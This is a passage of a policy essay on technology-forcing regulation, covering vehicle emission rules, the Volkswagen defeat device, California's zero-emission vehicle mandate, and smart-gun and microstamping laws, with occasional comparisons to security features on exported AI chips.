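Chrysler had been spending about a third as much on emission control, per dollar of sales, as Ford and General Motors. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products as its catalyst supplier, even though Engelhard's catalysts had done best in Chrysler's own tests. Price was a dominant reason, and the difference was about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus seriously doubted that Chrysler had made a good-faith effort, but he accepted that it had, largely because a finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975.

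The carmakers could not rule out that a competitor would comply. General Motors had reason to prepare if Ford might be ready, and by 1973 Honda was close to selling a clean engine in the United States. If most of the industry could pass, the government could let a laggard lose sales without stopping car production. That threat is easier to believe than a threat to shut down the industry, but it works only when several companies compete and at least one makes real progress.

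The hearings on whether to suspend the limits probably helped too, because they gave the EPA a better idea of what was possible. The 1969 settlement had forbidden carmakers to share research on emission controls, and Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, says that this left an "information vacuum". During the hearings, held between 1972 and 1975, the EPA used subpoenas to get test results from carmakers and suppliers. A company that wanted a delay under the suspension clause had to put its evidence on record alongside evidence from its competitors and the catalyst makers.

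The best statistical evidence comes from patents. Lee and colleagues used patents on car emission control from 1970 to 1998 to examine whether each company's patenting followed the introduction and strictness of the rules. They also interviewed experts who had worked on the technology. They found that the standards induced innovation and American companies became more innovative relative to foreign rivals. This supports the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed regulation can prompt enough innovation to offset the cost of complying.

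The study's long period is useful because the rules were strict in the 1970s, changed little until the late 1980s, and then became stricter again. But the study covers a single industry, so it can't easily separate the effect of the rules from that of other events that influenced car research, such as the rise in oil prices. Patent counts are also a poor measure of an invention's quality. In 1973 the National Academy of Sciences thought Honda's engine was superior to the converter, regardless of what American companies were patenting.

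The expected cost to drivers was lower than many people had feared. The Academy estimated that the emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, including about $57 for the converter itself. In 1972 it had warned of stalling and hesitation, and said that nitrogen oxide controls could raise fuel use by up to 12%. By 1973 most witnesses expected little or no extra fuel use compared with 1973 cars, and Ruckelshaus put the likely maximum at 3 or 4%. These forecasts were made before the cars went on sale, but some came from companies with a reason to exaggerate the cost.

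### The case for giving the standards less credit

Before the 1970 Act, an inventor had already built a catalytic converter, suppliers were developing catalysts, and the main carmakers had the money to finish development. On this view, the Act pushed a half-developed device into production, which is much easier than forcing an invention. The three-way converter is a better example of forced invention, since it needed new sensors and controls, and it arrived five years after the original deadline for nitrogen oxides.

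The Justice Department's lawsuit suggests another reason for doubt. If the carmakers had agreed to hold back emission controls, breaking up the agreement might have produced much of the same technology without a deadline. The companies settled, so no court decided whether they had conspired. If there was no agreement, the slow progress before 1970 is strong evidence that competition alone would not have produced the technology.

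Resilience's article gives more of the credit to California, arguing that the technology would have developed more slowly if the state had not been willing to push carmakers in the early 1970s. Ruckelshaus's decision supports this to some extent, because he relied on California's existing regulators and testing system to introduce converters there first. But this argument shifts credit from one regulator to another, since California was also forcing technology by then. It would later go further by requiring cars with no exhaust.

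The strongest reason for caution is that several other things helped at the same time. The EPA could order oil companies to supply low-lead petrol, ten million new cars a year gave suppliers a huge market, and a laboratory could measure the result. Without the change in petrol, the converters would have failed however strict the deadline was. The standards were probably necessary for converters to arrive by 1975, but they were not nearly enough on their own.

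### How courts came to treat feasibility

*International Harvester* left the EPA with the burden of defending its forecasts. Later rulings gave regulators more room.

In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), a Missouri power company told the Supreme Court that it could not afford to meet the state's limits on sulphur dioxide, and that the technology to do so did not exist. The Court held that the EPA could not reject a state's clean air plan on those grounds, because Congress had meant the requirements to force companies to develop new technology. The company could still raise these objections with the state, which was free to write a more lenient plan as long as the air met the national standard.

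*NRDC v. EPA* (1981) concerned limits on soot from diesel cars. The EPA had based its 1985 limit on a filter that was still in development. General Motors said the limit was infeasible, while the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the agency's rules too weak. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules. It said that if nobody had shown a basic theoretical obstacle, the EPA had to identify the main steps left in developing the filter and give plausible reasons to think that industry could complete them in time. The agency didn't have to prove that the finished filter would work.

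The main difference from 1973 was that carmakers had several years before the diesel limit took effect, so the EPA could correct a mistake before companies had committed their factories. In 1973 the deadline was too close for that.

In all three rulings, the courts assumed that the difficulty was engineering or cost. A court asking whether the remaining steps are plausible would look for obstacles in the device itself, and the test does not cover people who will try to defeat the device.

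### When drivers and carmakers defeat the device

Car owners were the first to try to defeat the emission rules. Ruckelshaus explained in his decision that a car with a failed converter drives exactly as it did before, so its owner has no practical reason to care. Leaded petrol was cheaper than unleaded, and cars built for unleaded had narrow filler necks to keep out the wider nozzles on leaded pumps. Some owners widened the opening or used a funnel to fill up with leaded petrol. Others removed the converter because they believed it reduced engine power.

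Congress was slow to respond. The 1970 Act barred only manufacturers and dealers from disabling emission controls. Congress added repair shops in 1977 and everyone else in 1990. Ruckelshaus had said that carmakers should make such interference difficult where possible, but that they would not be liable if an owner ignored the instructions and used leaded petrol. A carmaker that had printed the right warning therefore had little to lose when its converters failed for that reason.

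This kind of cheating reduced the benefit of the rules but did not eliminate it. The total reduction in pollution depended on the average car, and most owners never interfered with their converters. An owner who disabled one affected only that car.

Cheating by manufacturers is more serious, because one decision can affect every car of a model. A defeat device is a part or software that reduces emission control in normal driving but not during the official test. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled federal claims that their engines switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving setting on the highway.

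Volkswagen's case is the best known. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, funded the work and was not looking for fraud. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although the same models had passed the laboratory test. When Californian and federal officials asked for an explanation, Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall that made little difference. It admitted the fraud only in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

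According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect the official test, and it turned on full emission control only then. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, going back to the 2009 model year. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

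Volkswagen had passed the test for six years because it knew exactly what the test would be. The standard 1975 procedure drives a car through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, which makes results comparable but also easy for software to recognise the test. Within a week of accusing the company, the EPA told carmakers that it would add unannounced tests under other driving conditions. The European Union began requiring on-road tests of new models in 2017.

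Both changes make it harder for software to detect that a car is being tested. They work because anyone can buy or borrow a car, drive it anywhere and measure its exhaust with equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control.

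## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

Carmakers met the 1970 limits by adding equipment to ordinary petrol cars. In 1990 California required them to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. In practice that meant battery cars, and the batteries weren't good enough. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, changed the rule at least nine times between 1996 and 2022.

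### The quotas of 1990

According to CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*, the first version of the mandate required 2% of the vehicles that large manufacturers produced for sale in California to be zero-emission in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. McConnell and Leard (2021), in *Pushing New Technology into the Market*, call the policy technology forcing because no manufacturer had yet produced zero-emission cars.

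The mandate was formally a performance standard, but *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler 2021) argues that it implied particular technologies, because the battery car was the most practical zero-emission vehicle of the day. The car's weakness was that its battery wore out long before the rest of it. Eisler notes that at CARB's hearings in September 1990, a battery expert, Andrew Wortman, cited a Department of Energy study of standard lead-acid batteries. Drivers would have to replace them every 15 months at $3,000 to $4,000 each time, or $21,000 to $28,000 for seven replacements over ten years. CARB therefore had good evidence that the existing battery was inadequate, and it gave the industry eight years to find a better one.

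### How the early quotas disappeared

By 1996 the better battery was still not in commercial production. The EPRI Journal (1996), the magazine of the electricity industry's research institute, reported that an expert panel had recently concluded that new types, which stored more energy and delivered more power, could reach that stage within five years, or by about 2001. Carmakers would therefore probably have had to use the old batteries to meet the 1998 quota. In 1996 CARB removed the quotas for 1998 and 2001 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003.

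The delay made sense on engineering grounds, but the new schedule was odd. The original plan let carmakers build up from 2% to 10% over five years. Under the new one, they did not have to sell any electric cars in 2002, but electric cars had to make up 10% of their output in 2003. Because CARB had just dropped the 2% quota, carmakers had little reason to believe it would enforce a 10% one.

CARB could have kept a small quota so that carmakers learned to build electric cars in quantity, as the EPA had done for catalytic converters with its 1973 interim limits. Carmakers agreed to supply some demonstration cars, but the regulation no longer required any electric cars before 2003.

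The battery panel's finding suggests that CARB had a technical reason for its 1996 decision to delay, apart from any lobbying by carmakers. Brown, in an article about the decision, objects to accounts that explain such policies only by competition between interest groups, partly because governments can adopt policies that challenge powerful industries.

In 1998 CARB began giving partial credit for extremely clean cars that still had an engine. It reviewed the rule again in 2000 and voted unanimously to keep it, but CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* lists the board's worries about the lack of electric cars on sale, the demand for them and their cost. In June 2000 a second battery panel gave CARB its assessment, *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000).

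In August the Los Angeles Times (2000) described a report in which CARB staff conceded that a typical electric car could cost up to $20,000 more than a petrol one in the early years. The cars were essentially hand-built and used expensive prototype battery packs, so the 1996 panel's five-year forecast was starting to look optimistic. Carmakers took the cost as proof that the mandate was unreasonable. CARB's staff replied that it would fall if carmakers built more of the cars and marketed them aggressively. Neither side could prove its point without a large production run.

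In 2001 CARB rewrote the requirement again. The table shows what each version would have required of a large manufacturer.

| Version | 1998 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% zero-emission | 5% zero-emission | 10% zero-emission |
| 1996 | No quota | No quota | 10% zero-emission |
| 1998 | No quota | No quota | 10%, with partial credit for extremely clean cars |
| 2001 | No quota | No quota | 2% zero-emission, 2% advanced partial (such as hybrids), 6% partial |

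The total was still 10%, but cars that burned petrol could now make up eight percentage points of it. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the new requirement at 4,450 to 15,450 zero-emission vehicles, starting in 2003. At an extra $20,000 each, that would have cost the industry $89 million to $309 million a year.

Even this version did not take effect on time. Opponents sued in January 2002, and a federal district judge issued a preliminary injunction that stopped CARB from enforcing the 2001 changes for 2003 and 2004 model-year cars. CARB amended the rule in 2003 to better match the state of the technology, and the parties agreed to end the lawsuit.

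A CARB staff paper from April 2003 shows that little of the programme's effect on air quality depended on pure electric cars. Staff estimated that their proposal would cut smog-forming pollutants by about 5.5 tons a day in 2020, compared with having no mandate. That was about 0.2 tons more than under the 2001 version, which had a 2% quota for pure zero-emission cars. The mandate included electric cars mainly to keep carmakers working on the technology, and staff claimed that the proposal maintained "significant pressure" to do so.

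### Reviews and credits

CARB adjusted the mandate in two ways. First, it reviewed the technology regularly. It did this every two years in the 1990s, and later commissioned outside panels and held technical symposia. The reviews narrowed the gap between what CARB knew and what the companies knew. They also allowed CARB to correct a mistake without abandoning the programme. If it had enforced the 1998 quota, drivers might have been left with thousands of cars that needed a new battery every 15 months, and the mandate might not have survived the complaints.

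However, carmakers also learned from the reviews that the quotas were negotiable. CARB's reviews had no limit like the one in the 1970 Act's suspension clause, and in 1996 they led CARB to cancel two quotas at once. CARB's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) says that the underlying goal "never changed", but carmakers plan factories around the dates and quantities they must meet.

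Suppose that developing an electric car would cost a company $100 million and that missing the quota would cost it $300 million. If the quota is its only reason to develop the car, it should do so only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is more than one in three. After the changes of 1996 and 1998, a sensible executive could easily have put the chance lower than that. Companies that spent the money to meet the quota would then have been worse off than those that waited, the outcome the D.C. Circuit had feared in 1973 for the leading carmaker.

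The second way was to let companies trade credits. Carmakers earn credits for delivering zero-emission or very clean cars, and a company that falls short can buy them from one with more than it needs. Tesla, which sells only battery cars, made more than $500 million selling credits after 2009, according to Capital & Main, and Fiat Chrysler bought many of them.

Tradable credits solved a problem that the EPA never quite solved in the 1970s, when it could not punish Chrysler without risking the company's closure. A carmaker that falls behind can buy credits from its competitors and keep selling cars. This penalty is small enough for a regulator to enforce, and the money goes to companies that did develop the technology.

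But credits also make it easy to loosen a rule without appearing to. Under the January 2001 version, a manufacturer earned four credits for each "neighbourhood" electric vehicle it sold in the 2001 and 2002 model years, and could bank them for later. These vehicles are closer to golf carts than to family cars. Automotive Fleet's *California Air Resources Board Proposes Revisions to ZEV Mandate* (2001) reported that by December CARB was proposing a 75% cap on the use of banked credits.

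Credit trading also depends on averages. A very clean car makes up for a dirty one because people breathe the combined exhaust of all cars. AI chips with a security feature would not make up for chips without it, because smugglers would look for the ones without it.

### The 2035 rule and the fight over the waiver

CARB strengthened the mandate in 2012, when it combined its rules on smog and greenhouse gases, and again in 2022. The 2022 rule, Advanced Clean Cars II, covers model years 2026 to 2035 and ends with a complete phase-out of new petrol-only cars. (CARB's programme also counts plug-in hybrids.)

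California needs federal permission for rules like this. The Clean Air Act bans states from setting their own car emission standards, but it requires the EPA to waive the ban for California unless one of three narrow grounds for refusal applies. Other states may then copy California's rules. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that 19 have done so, including the District of Columbia, and that the states using California's current standards made up 40% of new car sales in 2022.

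The EPA granted the waiver for the 2022 rule in December 2024 (Nelson Mullins, 2025). Two months later, the Trump administration sent the waiver to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rules. Both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian considered such waivers to be orders, which the Act doesn't cover (Mondaq, *Clearing The Air*). Congress still adopted resolutions on 22 May 2025 against this waiver and two others for trucks (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of California v. United States*), and Trump signed them on 12 June.

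California and ten other states sued the same day. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that three trade groups representing carmakers or dealers had a right to join the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. As of autumn 2026, no court had decided whether Congress's action was lawful.

In June 2026 the EPA tried the same approach on four older waivers, some dating back to 2009, announcing that it was sending them to Congress. California sued again. On 2 September Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the EPA to restore the waivers to their previous status while the case continues. The administration has asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn her order (Goldberg (2026), *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*), and oil and gas groups supported the request in early November (Setty (2026), *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must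 Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*).

As of late 2026, the 2035 rule is blocked, but California still enforces its older standards. According to Grist, a third lawsuit could do more lasting damage because the administration is using it to dispute the state's basic authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

The changes in Washington have hurt companies that planned for a stricter rule. Ford is dropping several electric models, Honda has cancelled a planned series, and Volkswagen has stopped making its ID.4 electric car in the United States (Los Angeles Times' *Trump is trying to terminate EVs in California. Is that even possible?* (2026)). Federal policy was not the only reason, since Volkswagen cited market conditions. CARB weakened its own quotas in the 1990s, but this time the federal government weakened them, and a better review by CARB could not have prevented that.

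Even without the legal fight, the 2035 target would be hard to meet. Zero-emission vehicles made up 19.1% of new car sales in the state in the third quarter of 2026, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). To reach 100% in 2035, the share would have to rise by about nine percentage points a year, but the second-quarter share fell in both 2025 and 2026. *What the Auto Industry Isn't Telling You About California's Clean Vehicle Rules*, a defence of the rule by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that carmakers can comply with fewer sales than the rule's opponents claim. That may be true of the early years, but it seems less plausible for 2035.

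### Whether the mandate moved the technology

Sales figures are a poor measure of the mandate's effect on the technology, particularly in the years when carmakers sold hardly any electric cars. In *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, Sierzchula and Nemet (2015) draw on a case study of California's rules and propose looking at patents and prototypes, which appear years before a product does. This is a sensible way for a regulator to find out early whether companies are trying. Both measures have weaknesses, though. For example, a company can build a prototype mainly to impress the regulator or to show how expensive the technology is.

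Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert's *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (2015) uses patent and sales data from 1990 to 2013 to study carmakers' lobbying and innovation together. It divides their responses into defensive ones, such as opposing the mandate or trying to slow it down, and proactive ones, such as supporting it or trying to shape it. Companies that wanted to protect their existing business combined innovation and lobbying differently from those that hoped to profit from the new technology. Over time carmakers moved towards the second group. A companion study, Wesseling, Farla and colleagues' *Car Manufacturers' Changing Political Strategies on the ZEV Mandate* (2014), follows their political tactics from 2000 to 2013.

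The shift in carmakers' attitudes is evidence that they didn't always oppose the mandate, but it doesn't show that the mandate caused the shift. A company might become more supportive of an electric car quota because the quota pushed it to develop the cars, or because batteries improved for other reasons and made the quota cheaper to meet.

Other rules also encouraged work on electric cars. Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* examines company-level patents from 2000 to 2016 and finds that fuel-economy and greenhouse-gas standards were a robust driver of zero-emission technology, mostly electric cars and hydrogen fuel cells. Taxes also contributed. The standards limit a car's fuel use or emissions without requiring a particular number of electric cars, so governments may be able to encourage much of the same research without a quota. The study found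 no evidence that the policies reduced research on conventional engines. It doesn't cover the mandate's first decade, when the technology was least ready.

Established carmakers may also have been the wrong companies to pressure. Luetkehaus (2024), in *Looking Under the Hood*, studied 30 listed manufacturers from 2001 to 2020 and found that policies meant to raise demand for new technology had less effect on companies that were more committed to the existing one. If so, California may have achieved more through the money a newcomer like Tesla earned from credits than by pressuring the companies its 1990 quotas targeted.

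Electric car batteries may owe little to California. Lithium-ion cells, which most electric cars now use, first sold in quantity in camcorders, laptops and phones, and electronics companies would have made them lighter and cheaper without any mandate on cars. Chinese and European policy then helped to create a much larger market for electric cars than California could. Brian Gase, an executive at the electric carmaker Rivian, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "mandated EVs and they put money behind it and the industry surged". General Motors' president, Mark Reuss, explained his company's investment in electric cars by saying that "the whole world is moving that way", according to Grist.

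These causes are very hard to separate. The same carmakers sell in California, Europe and China, and a better battery developed for one market soon appears in the others. Comparing California with the rest of the United States doesn't help much, because many other states copied its rules. Fully electric cars made up 16.3% of new sales in California in the third quarter of 2026 and 6.4% nationally, but California also offers its own subsidies and has more than 216,000 public chargers. National sales fell sharply when the federal government ended its $7,500 tax credit in September 2025, which suggests price matters a great deal to buyers.

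A better test would compare the large manufacturers that had to meet the 1990 quotas with the smaller ones that did not, before and after each change in the rule. If the mandate worked, the large manufacturers' patenting should have fallen relative to the smaller ones' after 1996, when California dropped the early quotas. The comparison would still be imperfect, because large and small carmakers differ in many other ways.

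### A failure or a long investment

Collantes and Sperling (2008) noted in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* that some people considered the mandate a policy failure while others credited it with starting a revolution in clean cars. Both opinions are still defensible, partly because they concern different periods.

The mandate counts as a failure only if carmakers' early spending left them with little they could use later and lithium-ion batteries would have reached cars at about the same time anyway. The second condition looks fairly likely. The first is less certain, because engineers who worked on motors and control systems in the 1990s may have used what they learned in later cars with better batteries. The history of the quotas favours the view that the mandate failed, since none of the original three took effect as written and the carmakers were right that the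 batteries weren't ready.

The mandate was a worthwhile investment only if it brought good electric cars to market noticeably sooner than electronics companies and foreign governments would have without it. The most plausible way it could have done so is through credits. Tesla earned its $500 million from them when it was a young company that could have run out of money, and its success may have persuaded other carmakers to take electric cars seriously. This argument assumes that Tesla would have failed or grown much more slowly without the credits, which can't be tested. Even if that is true, the mandate mainly helped get cars on the road after a usable battery existed, which is a lesser achievement than forcing the battery's development.

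## Smart guns, microstamped cartridges and drunk-driving detectors

The emission limits and electric car quotas had fixed starting dates, so they had to be postponed whenever the technology fell behind. Legislators can avoid this by making a requirement take effect only once the technology is found to be ready. New Jersey did this for smart guns in 2002, California for pistols that mark their cartridges in 2007, and Congress, more loosely, for drunk-driving detectors in 2021. Like chip security features, and unlike exhaust equipment, these devices are meant to restrain people who would want them to fail. None of the three laws has yet brought its device into general use.

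| | New Jersey smart guns (2002) | California microstamping (2007) | Drunk-driving detectors (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | One smart gun reaching one dealer anywhere in the United States | The state certifying that the technology is available | A federal safety rule, due by November 2024 |
| Who must comply | Gun dealers in New Jersey | Makers of new pistol models | Carmakers |
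| Who gains from defeating the device | Thieves and other unauthorized users | Anyone planning a shooting, and whoever supplied the gun | Drivers over the alcohol limit |
| How the regulator measures compliance | The attorney general compares the gun with a legal definition | Fired cartridges must carry a readable code | A laboratory test that is still in development |
| What happens if the device is not ready | The duty never starts | After certification, makers can't introduce new models | The agency may take up to three more years |

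### New Jersey and the first smart gun

A smart gun fires only for authorised users, so a child or a thief can't use it. New Jersey's law calls it a "personalized handgun", and Courthouse News lists radio tags, fingerprint readers and magnetic codes among the methods the legislature had in mind. The law was technology forcing by design, since its sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, wanted it to spur "research, development and manufacture" (Rose 2014, *A New Jersey Law That's Kept Smart Guns Off Shelves Nationwide*).

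New Jersey's *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014) explains that smart guns counted as available once a maker had delivered one production model to one licensed dealer in any state. Thirty months later, New Jersey dealers would have had to stop selling all other handguns. NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, notes that the law exempted sales to police. The attorney general had to report on availability every six months until smart guns met that test.

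On paper, the law favored inventors. It couldn't require the impossible, because its mandate would take effect only after a smart gun was on the market, and the first company to sell one could expect little competition for New Jersey's handgun buyers for a while.

But the companies best placed to make a smart gun stood to lose money by selling one. Suppose an established gunmaker earns $2 million a year from ordinary handguns in New Jersey and expects a smart gun to earn $500,000 a year nationwide. Launching it puts the $2 million at risk. The company might recover some of that money by selling smart guns to New Jersey buyers willing to accept them. Waiting costs it little as long as no competitor launches one.

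A newcomer with no ordinary guns to sell didn't have this problem, but it still needed a dealer. Dealers made most of their money from ordinary guns, and many of their customers strongly opposed the law. The first dealer to stock a smart gun, even in Texas, would have triggered the end of ordinary handgun sales in New Jersey. Opponents therefore only had to put pressure on whichever dealer went first.

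This happened in 2014. The German company Armatix was already selling a pistol in Europe, the iP1, that fired only when it was close to a special wristwatch. A Maryland dealer planned to stock it but backed off after an angry reaction from gun owners. On 2 May Weinberg offered to have her own law repealed if the National Rifle Association promised to stop opposing smart guns. Later that month the Brady Campaign, a gun control group, sued New Jersey because the state had not filed the required reports for years. The group claimed there was evidence that smart guns were already available, which would have started the 30 months.

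In November the attorney general found that they weren't. According to a passage from the finding reproduced by The Truth About Guns, a site hostile to gun control, the iP1 didn't meet the definition of a gun that only an authorized user can fire, because anyone could fire it if it was within 10 inches of the watch. The Brady Campaign then dropped its suit.

The attorney general's reading was probably legally right. The watch shows only that it is near the gun, not who is holding the gun, much as a chip's signed reply shows that its secret key is nearby but doesn't identify the user. Still, the iP1 would have stopped a child who found the gun in a drawer while its owner was in another room, which is the danger that the name "Childproof Handgun Law" suggests. It would not have stopped somebody who seized the gun from its owner in a struggle, and the law's definition did not distinguish between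 the two cases.

The trigger also gave the attorney general a strong reason to read the definition strictly, because finding that the iP1 qualified would have banned nearly every handgun on sale in the state in favour of one model. A trigger with milder consequences would have made it easier to accept an imperfect device.

The legislature replaced almost all of the law in 2019. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, by the gun control group Giffords, confirms that the state never implemented the old requirement in the 16 years it was in force. Under the new law, a commission approves smart guns and dealers must offer at least one approved model, with a six-month licence suspension for a third offence. Dealers can still sell all other guns, so a maker who launches a smart gun no longer puts anyone's existing business at risk.

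Smart guns reached American buyers after the change. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* reports that Biofire said it would begin shipping one in March 2024. Lodestar followed in 2026 with a $980 pistol that recognises fingerprints or a PIN. This timing fits the theory that the 2002 law kept smart guns off the market but doesn't prove it, because fingerprint sensors also improved a great deal over the same years and demand was always doubtful. In a Johns Hopkins survey, only 18% of gun owners said they were likely to buy a smart gun once they considered the extra cost, and 70% worried that it wouldn't work when needed. Some of the reluctance seems to come from fear that smart guns will lead to mandates, so the old law may still be discouraging buyers.

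A chip law with this kind of trigger would require every exported chip to have a tamper-resistant security module once one company sold a chip with one. Nvidia would have a reason not to sell the first. This is an extreme form of the weakness in rules based on the best available technology. The trigger might still work if a rival, such as AMD, expected to supply the module sooner than Nvidia could. But in New Jersey opponents only had to frighten off one dealer, and large cloud companies, which buy most of their chips from Nvidia, could put similar pressure on a smaller chipmaker.

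### Microstamping in California

Two engineers, Todd Lizotte and Orest Ohar, developed microstamping in the 1990s while using lasers to engrave logos on firing pins, according to *Why Does the Gun Industry Oppose Microstamping*, by the gun control campaign Smoking Gun. The firing pin strikes a cartridge to set it off. If the pin carries a microscopic code, each shot can press that code into the metal of the cartridge. A semiautomatic pistol ejects the empty case after each shot, and gunmen often leave the cases behind. Police can look up the code in a database and learn the gun's make, model and serial number without finding the gun.

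California's 2007 law required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp an identifying code on the cartridges they fire, but only after the state had certified that the technology was available free of patent restrictions. The state did so in 2013. Gunmakers couldn't delay the requirement by keeping microstamping pistols off the market, as they could have under New Jersey's smart-gun law. However, the certification concerned patents, so it was little evidence that a gunmaker could produce a pistol that leaves a readable code every time.

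Gunmakers did not make any pistols that met California's microstamping requirement. Models that the state had approved before 2013 could stay on sale, so a company that refused to comply lost only the ability to sell new models there. California added no new semiautomatic pistols to its list of approved handguns for ten years. The list shrank by roughly half as makers retired or redesigned older models, according to industry figures cited in CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, an article on a gun-trade site.

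Gunmakers could keep refusing because no competitor complied. In the 1970s a carmaker had to worry that Honda or General Motors would meet the emission limits first and take its customers. A gunmaker that held out in California lost nothing to competitors, because none of them could sell new models there either. A company that did comply would have had the only new pistol models in the state, but it would have angered gun owners in the other 49 states and shown legislators there that the requirement was practical.

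Supporters of microstamping think manufacturers boycotted the requirement, while the industry argues that the technology didn't work. Both may be true. The requirement led to no microstamping pistols, so there is no field data and the evidence comes from small trials.

### Whether the code survives

In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reviewed those trials in a seven-page letter to Brian Babin, the chairman of the House science committee. NIST had never researched microstamping. The letter is known mainly through opponents of microstamping, particularly CAT Outdoors and NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026). Both stress the letter's criticisms, though CAT Outdoors also reports the results that favour microstamping.

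At best, codes were still readable after 2,500 rounds in some tests. But readability was inconsistent and varied with the pistol, the shape of the firing pin and the ammunition. Lacquered cartridges gave worse results. Gunpowder residue can fill the engraving, and pins wear down with use. They can also smear the code by striking twice or dragging across the metal.

NIST also found that nobody had run a large, independent blind study, in which examiners read codes without knowing the right answer. The existing studies used few examiners and one manufacturer's stamps, so NIST could not estimate how often police would misread a code in practice. This is a serious gap for a tracing system because a misread code, unlike one too worn to trace, might lead police to an innocent owner.

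Deliberate removal is a bigger problem than wear. Researchers removed the code with a sharpening stone, a hammer or a small file, and the pistol worked as before. An owner can also replace the firing pin with an unmarked one, which some people do as routine maintenance. NIST concluded that there is no realistic way to prevent this. In the terms used earlier for chips, both the one-off cost of finding a method and the cost of repeating it are close to zero.

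Supporters can fairly reply that many shootings are unplanned and many gunmen careless, so the code would still help in some cases. Smoking Gun also argues that it would deter straw buyers, people who buy guns for someone who can't legally buy their own. A straw buyer who passes on a marked pistol has to trust its new owner to remove the code. This is more convincing than the claim that the code would expose professional criminals, but it assumes that straw buyers know about microstamping and don't know they could remove the code themselves with a sharpening stone.

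NIST also noted that criminals mostly get their guns by theft, on the street or from friends and relatives, so a trace would often end with a lawful first buyer. The same is true of serial numbers, which police trace anyway because the first buyer can be a useful lead. Exporters' records of smuggled AI chips are a similar lead, since they usually end at a shell company or reseller.

California's justice department was much more positive, declaring microstamping viable in July 2025. It found that engraved pins regularly leave readable codes, even after sustained firing, according to Smoking Gun's *California Finds Microstamping Viable*. New Jersey's attorney general had reached a similar conclusion in February 2024. The California finding quoted by Smoking Gun covers pins that owners leave alone, while NIST also considered tampering, so these findings conflict less with NIST's than they seem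 to. The evidence for the location-check prototypes on Nvidia's chips is limited in the same way, since nobody has tested them against an owner who wants them to fail.

### The 2023 ruling and the revised law

In March 2023 a federal judge in California blocked the 2007 microstamping requirement, along with rules requiring two other safety features, in *Boland v. Bonta*. He applied a test from the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, under which a gun law must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation, so his reason had nothing to do with engineering. The state appealed over the other two features but not over microstamping, which left the block on that requirement in place.

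NRA-ILA argues that no law requiring microstamping can pass the *Bruen* test, because there can be no tradition of requiring a new technology. If courts accept that argument, American gun laws can rarely force new technology. No comparable right protects chip exports, so a chip mandate wouldn't face this obstacle.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a replacement, SB 452, in September 2023. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, the law removed microstamping from the state's list of required handgun features and set up a series of decisions instead. The department had until 1 March 2025 to investigate whether the technology was viable, and then had to publish performance standards for makers of microstamping parts. It issued the finding more than four months late. By 1 July 2027 it must decide whether the parts are commercially available at reasonable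 prices. If it decides they are, dealers will not be able to sell semiautomatic pistols made or delivered to them from 1 January 2028 unless the pistols have a microstamping certificate.

Times of San Diego's *Gov. Newsom Signs Sen. Blakespear's Bill* (2023) quotes the sponsor, state senator Catherine Blakespear, calling the technology "readily available". But under her law, nothing happens in 2028 unless the state reaches the same conclusion.

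The most interesting change is in who can supply the device. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *SB 452 Analysis* defines a microstamping-enabled pistol as one whose part was installed by the manufacturer or by someone licensed by the state. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the work can be as simple as engraving an existing firing pin. A small engraving company could therefore make the technology available even if every gunmaker refused. The requirement would create a market for such a company, which has no ordinary pistol sales to lose. This avoids the main flaw in New Jersey's law, though the state still needs at least one such company to invest before the company knows whether the requirement will take effect.

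Chip rules could copy this only in part. An outside company could supply a device that attaches to a server, but a security module inside the chip's package needs the chipmaker's cooperation.

The decision due in 2027 will also depend on the cost of microstamping, which nobody has established. Lizotte estimates $3 to $10 a gun in high-volume production, while the industry says that retooling would add more than $200 to the retail price. The higher figure may well include the cost of changing whole production lines, which a separate engraver wouldn't need to do. Neither figure includes the database. New York spent $30 million over 11 years on a database of cartridge images, then stopped funding it because it had done so little good.

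The justice department's performance standards could still require that the stamping parts resist filing or replacement. If they don't, a pistol can pass California's precise readability test on the day of sale and fail it ten minutes later, once someone has filed down or replaced those parts.

### Cars that detect drunk drivers

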